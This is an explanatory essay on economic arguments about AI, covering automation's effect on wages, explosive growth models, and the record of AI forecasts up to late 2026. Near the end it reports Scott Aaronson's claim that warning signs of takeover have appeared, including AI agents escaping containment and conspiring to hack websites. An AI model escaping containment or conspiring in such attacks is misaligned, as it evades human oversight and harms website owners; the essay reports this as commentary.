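| A burst of automation | Many tasks very quickly, with a long tail of harder ones left over | They collapse, then recover once companies have built enough machines |

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though the economy grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. In the scenario with a burst of automation, people never run out of tasks but still go through a period of very low wages, so the fact that some human tasks remain does not guarantee that the rebuttal holds.

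Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a more general version of the rule about a tenth of the machine's rent. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Nobody then pays a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. This also limits the share of national income that can go to workers:

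labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H),

where Q is the total computing power of the economy's machines and H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. When Q equals H, workers receive at most half of all income. When Q is 99 times H, they receive at most 1 per cent. The economy can go on growing, but wages no longer grow with it.

Restrepo doesn't expect machines to take every job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which need not. In his account, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may never be worth automating. People would keep doing that work because it pays too little to justify using computers on it, so it would not be a source of rising wages.

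He nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. Suppose a few workers moved to a zone without AI and kept producing things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least as much outside it. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. It also compares AGI with an economy in which people do all the work. Wages in Korinek and Suh's simplest model collapse to a similar level, because full automation reduces them to what people would earn without machines. The two models therefore agree more than they seem to. Most people today earn far more than they could without machines, so neither result is very reassuring for them.

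### Scarce computers, human service and slow adoption

People who expect wages to hold up can reply that computing power will be scarce for a long time. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, all the world's computers together matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year and 32 to 46 years if it doubled every two years.

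This is a serious argument, but the estimate is very rough, because a brain may use much more computation for a job than a machine needs. Korinek and Suh point out that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain uses the equivalent of billions. They also expect computing power to become ordinary capital once companies have built enough of it, though this may take a long time. In the table of rents, that change would move workers from the $500 row towards the $2 row.

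Another reply is that customers will keep paying for human company. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give judges and priests as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can technically do everything. They would not need to take a large share of spending. If workers' share of income fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent while the economy grew tenfold, their total pay would still rise by two thirds.

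Restrepo is less convinced that people will insist on a human. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most surely would not, but medicine is a hard test for the idea that people will want a human, because patients mainly want to get well. At a concert or in a confession, the human may be what people come for, and no amount of computing power can supply that. It is unclear whether there would be enough such work for billions of people, including those whose company others don't much enjoy.

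Slow diffusion, the obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would give workers more time to adjust. As a reader of a16z's article objected, farming took most of a century to shrink, so few farmers had to change career overnight. In Restrepo's model, the effect on wages depends on what limits the pace of automation. If computing power is the limit, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is what AI has learned to do, companies automate each task as soon as AI masters it, and workers' pay drops suddenly when their last task is automated. Korinek and Suh find that deliberately slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the loss of output would grow. But slowing automation would only postpone the problem if machines eventually become able to do everything more cheaply.

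### Employment at the end of 2026

There is no mass unemployment so far. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Wages rose by 3 per cent over 12 months and prices by 3.7 per cent. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and another called it "shockingly weak" because hardly anyone is hiring. Either could be right about the economy, but we can learn little about AI from these figures alone. Investment in AI did create some of the new jobs by helping manufacturing to grow.

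Surveys of companies also show that AI has had little overall effect on employment. In studies that a16z collected, more than 90 per cent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the past three years. Only about 5 per cent of firms using AI reported any change in headcount, and increases were about as common as cuts.

The main evidence of harm concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in America. With data up to September 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. In the paper's August 2026 revision, with data up to June, the gap had grown to 19 per cent. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines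 were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help workers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The Stanford team tested other explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology companies or allowed for higher interest rates, but it shrank when they allowed for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The team presents its results as early indicators and does not claim to have proved that AI is the cause.

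Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in official survey data and did not find it. They expected it to show up in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and many companies were using AI. But unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. They list four other studies that found sizeable declines and four that found limited effects or pointed to other causes.

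Both results could be correct. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a sales manager widens the gap in the payroll data without adding to unemployment. The old rebuttal predicts this outcome, although the new job may pay less. The survey may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

European studies have found a similar pattern. In Germany, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), an ifo Institute working paper, reports falling employment among people starting their careers in exposed occupations, while overall employment is stable. "We see no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI," said the institute's president, Clemens Fuest. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. It found no significant difference in total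 employment between companies that used AI intensively and others.

Employers seldom blame AI. In ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29 per cent of German personnel managers said they were not hiring anyone straight out of education. Only 4 per cent of that group, or about one in a hundred of all the managers surveyed, gave AI and automation as the reason. Managers may not know how much AI has reduced their need for junior staff, but their answers are still a reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI.

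### What would show the premise failing

Trouble for young workers in jobs exposed to AI is only weak evidence that the premise is failing, because partial automation would cause it too. Typists and travel agents also lost work to machines, and the rebuttal still held. The evidence would be much stronger if displaced workers could not find comparable jobs elsewhere, or if the decline spread to experienced workers and to the occupations that AI currently helps.

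Automation's effect on employment depends as much on who does the new jobs as on which old ones disappear. Spreadsheets created work for financial analysts because no machine could do financial analysis. If companies gave new kinds of work to AI from the start, the savings from automation would still create work, but people wouldn't be doing it. Researchers could check this by listing the new occupations and tasks that appear each year and recording whether people or AI do them.

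Pay may offer an even more specific test. In the worked example, a person's wage depends on the cost of renting the machine that could replace them. If the price of AI services fell by half and wages fell with it in one occupation after another, people in those jobs would be paid only what it costs to rent a machine, and would no longer earn a premium for being hard to replace. Workers' share of national income should then fall too, though it can fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies.

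The unemployment rate is a poor indicator because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as America's November figures show. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be better, since most people that age are neither students nor pensioners. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. These claims could give early notice of layoffs, but graduates who have never had a job generally cannot file them, and the clearest effect in the payroll records is slower hiring of young people.

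Rising wages would not prove that the premise will continue to hold. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation at first raises wages and lowers them only once machines can do a large share of the tasks, so workers could be earning some of their highest wages shortly before wages fall.

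## "Economic growth has never been that fast"

Average income per person in America has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Some people who study AI now expect growth of 30 per cent a year or more, which would double the size of the economy in under three years. The stock rebuttal is that no technology has ever raised growth that much, so the forecast is not credible.

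Computers make the rebuttal especially persuasive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted after hearing how cheap computing was about to become. Growth stayed at 2 per cent, although many people would probably have expected most workers to become obsolete.

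### Growth over thousands of years

Those 150 years cover only a small part of economic history. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era. Someone in 1700 could have dismissed a forecast of 2 per cent annual growth on the same grounds, because no economy had kept that up for long.

Published estimates of the early world population are very rough, ranging from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from about 170 to 400 million for the year 1. These ranges imply average growth of 0.03 to 0.06 per cent a year. Growth was clearly very slow, but the data are too rough to show whether it then accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps. Smooth acceleration would suggest a continuing process that AI might restart, while a few jumps with unrelated causes would be much weaker evidence about what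 AI will do.

### Labour that can be built

In the standard model of growth, output depends on workers, machines and ideas. A country can use part of its output to build more machines, but each extra machine adds less if the number of workers stays the same. Doubling output without new ideas takes twice as many workers as well as twice as many machines. Ideas are different because everyone can use the same one at once.

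Labour is the input that a country cannot build. In the Malthusian era, though, more food led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. Erdil and Besiroglu use this loop to explain why growth accelerated. The loop broke when birth rates fell, and growth eventually levelled off. If this explanation is right, growth has stayed near 2 per cent because population no longer rises with output. AGI would be a kind of labour that companies could build, so the loop could start again.

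The speed of growth would depend on what AI workers cost. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy saving 20 per cent of its output would grow 30 per cent a year, even without new ideas, if it could build the equivalent of an average American worker for $15,000. They thought computer hardware in 2023 might already be that cheap, given software as efficient as a human brain. But that estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed.

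### The Baumol effect

A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers earn far more because they could otherwise take jobs in industries that have become more productive. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which the sectors that do not improve come to dominate spending. Conversely, information technology has earned only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of American income since 1985, according to Jones, because its prices fell so fast.

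A simple formula shows how this limits growth:

output = 1 / (a/X + (1 − a)/Z),

where a is the share of tasks that machines have taken over, X is productivity on those tasks and Z is productivity on the rest. Output, X and Z all start at 1. The table shows how much output rises if Z stays at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | X = 10 | X = 100 | X grows without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
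| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |
| 100% | 10-fold | 100-fold | No limit |

If machines do 90 per cent of tasks a hundred times better than before, the remaining 10 per cent take up 92 per cent of spending, so the dispute is over which tasks stay unautomated.

The last few tasks to be automated raise growth the most. If companies automate another 1 per cent of tasks each year, and machines do them at almost no cost, output grows by 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the fifty-first, 11 per cent in the ninety-first and 33 per cent in the ninety-seventh. Growth could therefore look normal for decades and then rise sharply, even if the pace of automation never changed.

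The table is pessimistic in assuming that nobody changes jobs. If all the workers and equipment from the automated 90 per cent of tasks moved to the other 10 per cent, Z would rise to 10 and the limit would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold. In practice many people could not retrain for the remaining work, so the limit is probably somewhere between those two figures.

### Nine objections and their odds

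Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine reasons why AI that could do most or all human work might still not produce explosive growth of 30 per cent a year, and judged how likely each was to prevent it.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot grow fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation happens too slowly | 10–33% |
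| AI is too hard to control or rely on | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth | 1–10% |

No single objection is likely to succeed, but together they matter a lot. If they were independent, the chance of all nine failing would be between 9 and 57 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because AI that can get round one bottleneck can probably get round others. They concluded that, given such AI, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20 per cent was unreasonably low.

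These numbers are judgements, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones. But the researchers based their first estimate for the second objection on history. One bottleneck, slowing population growth, appeared during the thirtyfold acceleration. Using a version of Laplace's rule, they got a 40 per cent chance that another would appear before growth sped up tenfold again. They lowered this substantially after looking at land, energy and capital individually.

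The stock rebuttal, that economic growth has never been that fast, is the eighth objection the paper considers. The paper accepts it for nearly every technology, including fusion power, which would be valuable but would not let companies build labour, as AI might. Making an exception for AI is reasonable if AI can replace nearly all human work, but anyone who doubts that it will can still use the rebuttal.

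### Jones on weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines improve much faster than people, so the economy gains by moving more tasks from people to machines. The estimate is tentative because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

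They also assume that tasks depend on each other more strongly than in the formula above. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by 50 per cent in the formula but by only 18 per cent in their model. Growth therefore accelerates slowly. If automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, it approaches 10 per cent by 2040, or 13 per cent in a newer run that Jones presented in May 2026. In that fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Although real income cannot become infinite, Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly".

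For the slow case, Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which machines eventually do everything and another in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth in the two futures is indistinguishable for 75 years, so anyone relying on growth figures alone could not tell which future was coming.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the weak links, where the rewards are greatest. He also thinks the model should include digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. He admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than modeling them.

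Others have built models that allow faster growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that runaway growth is possible when data and machines reinforce each other, even if tasks are interdependent. These models show that an explosion is possible despite weak links, not that it is likely.

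A more practical disagreement is about how soon robots will take over physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that machines will outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. The post's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, and it claims without support that this progress will carry over to physical work.

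The last weak link may be checking the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent, essential human oversight, would prevent runaway growth. But in the worked example, output could still rise 100-fold with 1 per cent of tasks left to people, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30 per cent a year.

### Harder research

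The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that AI could not keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, partly because good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement would take more research than the last. Human research provides good evidence for this. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. A team that included Jones found the same pattern in every case it examined. Its estimates imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 per cent.

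The main reply is that the number of AI researchers could grow along with the economy. Suppose machines do all the work, including research, and their number doubles. Output doubles because there are twice as many machines, and the extra research adds another 25 per cent, so output rises 2.5-fold. If the economy saves the same share of its output, the next doubling of machines takes four fifths as long. So growth can speed up even as research gets harder. The number of human researchers cannot grow this way, which is why the increasing difficulty of research has held growth back so far.

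This reply is weaker for the scenario Thorstad mainly targets, in which an AI company improves its software long before robots run the factories. The company cannot count on a growing supply of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case by treating efficiency gains as growth in the population of AI researchers, because the same chips can then run more of them. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double that population. Otherwise, each round of progress will add less research capacity than the next round requires, and growth will slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that shortages of human judgement or of computing power for experiments could also slow research. Thorstad's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden takeoff in one laboratory than to rule out explosive growth over several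 decades.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect nothing close to 30 per cent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. Even assuming that scenario, their typical 80 per cent range for annual growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 per cent. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. This stock rebuttal is weak if machines surpass people at most tasks. Others gave reasons that apply more directly, such as the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

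People's views about AI may imply faster growth than they predict when asked directly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They put the answers into the model behind their scenarios. The median result was 5.3 per cent growth in 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 10 per cent. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth, the median answer was about 2.5 per cent. The surveys used different samples and the model may exaggerate, but many people may not have worked out what their expectations about AI would mean for growth.

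### Which objections would survive AGI

The record of 2 per cent growth comes from a period when nobody could build workers, so it may not hold if that changes. The argument that research keeps getting harder is also much weaker if AI researchers can multiply. The Baumol effect would still hold under AGI, but it would limit growth only as long as some essential tasks stayed unautomated.

Governments could restrict AI no matter how capable it became, although the potential gains would make restrictions hard to maintain. From the 1780s England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

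Physical limits do not depend on the regime, but they are some way off. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, humanity uses about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and has built on about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. If the use of both grew by 30 per cent a year, the land would run out in about 16 years and the energy in about 26. More efficient technology would delay both limits, but they are a reason to expect explosive growth to end within decades, not to think it cannot start.

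GDP would be a late sign that the rebuttal was failing, because most of the acceleration comes when the last tasks are automated. Automation of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep could be an earlier sign. If robots were rewiring old buildings more cheaply than electricians by the early 2030s, economists would have a good reason to drop the rebuttal even if growth was still 2 per cent.

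## "AI is always overhyped"

Forecasts of mass unemployment and explosive growth assume that AI will become much more capable. Many people doubt this because AI researchers have made grand promises since the 1950s and have usually been wrong about the dates.

### How the rebuttal earned its record

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's words into a question. ELIZA understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might soon treat patients.

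Experts also expected too much from their own work. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists both predictions, along with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. The site collects failures, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covered a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters, including people writing decades apart, put it roughly 15 to 25 years away.

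Disappointed funders have repeatedly withdrawn money from AI. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences, and one of the organisers thought machine translation might be practical within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost about twice as much, and most of the funding stopped. Britain cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. In the late 1980s companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists.

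One reason Lighthill gave for the failures was what he called the combinatorial explosion. Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, but a 20-step problem has 10²⁰. A program could therefore be impressive when demonstrated on a small problem but useless on larger ones.

The rebuttal's premise is that methods that impress people on small, tidy problems will fail on harder ones. This was true of hand-written rules and brute-force search. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of data instead, and for more than a decade, larger models trained on more data have kept solving harder problems. The old failures are poor evidence about the new methods, unless these also succeed in demonstrations but fail in real work.

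### Forecasts that people have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute reported later that year that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly by forecasting politics and economics, where predicting no dramatic change is usually right.

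Enthusiasts did better over a shorter period. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
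| Score on FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. They also expected the public to worry much more about AI than it did. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than people who expected them later. A good forecasting score over one year is therefore weak evidence for anyone's forecast of the next ten years.

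*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how several groups' forecasts held up over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have forecast well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic than most members of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, but he also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

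These misses are less independent than they look. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is reasonable for someone who can't tell whether conditions have changed, but if the new trend continues, every forecast made that way will be too low. A forecaster who was wrong on five benchmarks may therefore have made the same mistake each time.

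The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress was too fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. At the higher rate, developments that the scenario fitted into a year take 16 months. They were grading their own work, but the error is small compared with those of the futurists Luu reviewed, whose predictions were often late by a factor of two to twenty. The scenario also underestimated AI companies' revenue. It predicted that the largest company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about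 $65 billion.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* explains that Bloom marks a problem as open when he has not seen a paper that solves it, and that GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

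Bloom's rebuttal is still right because he made a narrow claim about ten particular problems and had checked it. Others drew a wider lesson, such as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But the false announcement was evidence about how carefully OpenAI checked its claims, and only weak evidence about what its next models would do. GPT-5 had also done useful work by finding papers that a specialist had missed.

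The wider lesson held for less than a year. In 2026 AI systems began to solve Erdős problems that really were open. Sceptics could still suggest that no human had tried those problems, or that someone had already published something similar. By 3 August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. In September OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd notes that formally validating the solution could take several years. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's newsletter *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

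Hardly anyone had expected this. Todd reports that when more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

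Mathematicians have their own stock rebuttal for anyone who claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that such claims appear every year, and almost all of them are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had produced with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of a paper he published 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the steps before it.

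The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code ran without errors, and that it proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, in case a fault in Lean had let a mistake through. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines within a week.

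Torres reports that another draft proof, 940 pages long and written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. Someone relying on the old rebuttal would have dismissed both proofs and been right about one of them. Mathematicians could tell the two apart in about a day by checking them directly, without deciding how much weight to give a century and a half of failed attempts.

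### What the mathematics is evidence of

The results show that the premise behind the old rebuttal no longer holds for mathematical proof. AI went from school competitions to some of the hardest open problems without stalling. The results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI is starting to automate proof but that there is little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, but argues that if AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, it may not need them for much other valuable work either.

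More proofs may not mean more understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) described a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but the subject stalls. Litt offered this as a story and not a prediction, but it shows why AI's abilities and benefits need separate forecasts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs of an AI takeover. These included AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, including the Millennium problems. He thinks these signs have now appeared, and complains that sceptics respond to each one by naming something else that AI has yet to do.

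Sceptics can sometimes justify changing a test. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without it, which showed that the test measured less than they had thought. But a sceptic who gives up one test should explain what was wrong with it and name a new one that AI has not yet passed, because otherwise no result could count against the rebuttal.

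### Who changed their minds

Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was an important reason. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as solve problems, while an AI company mainly wants models that train more efficiently or score better, both of which it can measure. Such a company would gain enormously from a tireless researcher who tried thousands of combinations of known ideas.

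The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in the same month. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's forecasts. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given this only an even chance before 2029.

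The biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

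When a model gives an observation such a low probability, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The group decided that its model was wrong but could not work out why. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the gain, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. The group also used several other methods, such as extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated, and most pointed to 2027 or 2028. But many of these methods rely on the same company's recent data, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

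### Who did not

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of nine objections to explosive growth, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still doesn't seem to think AI is overhyped, since he expects that within a year it will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men thought the situation serious enough that society needs a plan.

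Ed Zitron, who called Meta a dying company shortly before its revenue jumped, has changed his mind much less. In December 2024 he claimed that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that together these claims imply AI had hardly improved since late 2023. Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive deserved to lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. In mid-2026 he admitted that AI had made limited improvements.

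Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the original posts, and left out predictions that were too vague to test. He also left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It came true but was uninformative, because any company that loses money must do one or the other. A different selection would change the score somewhat, but Zitron would still have been wrong about claims he made with total confidence.

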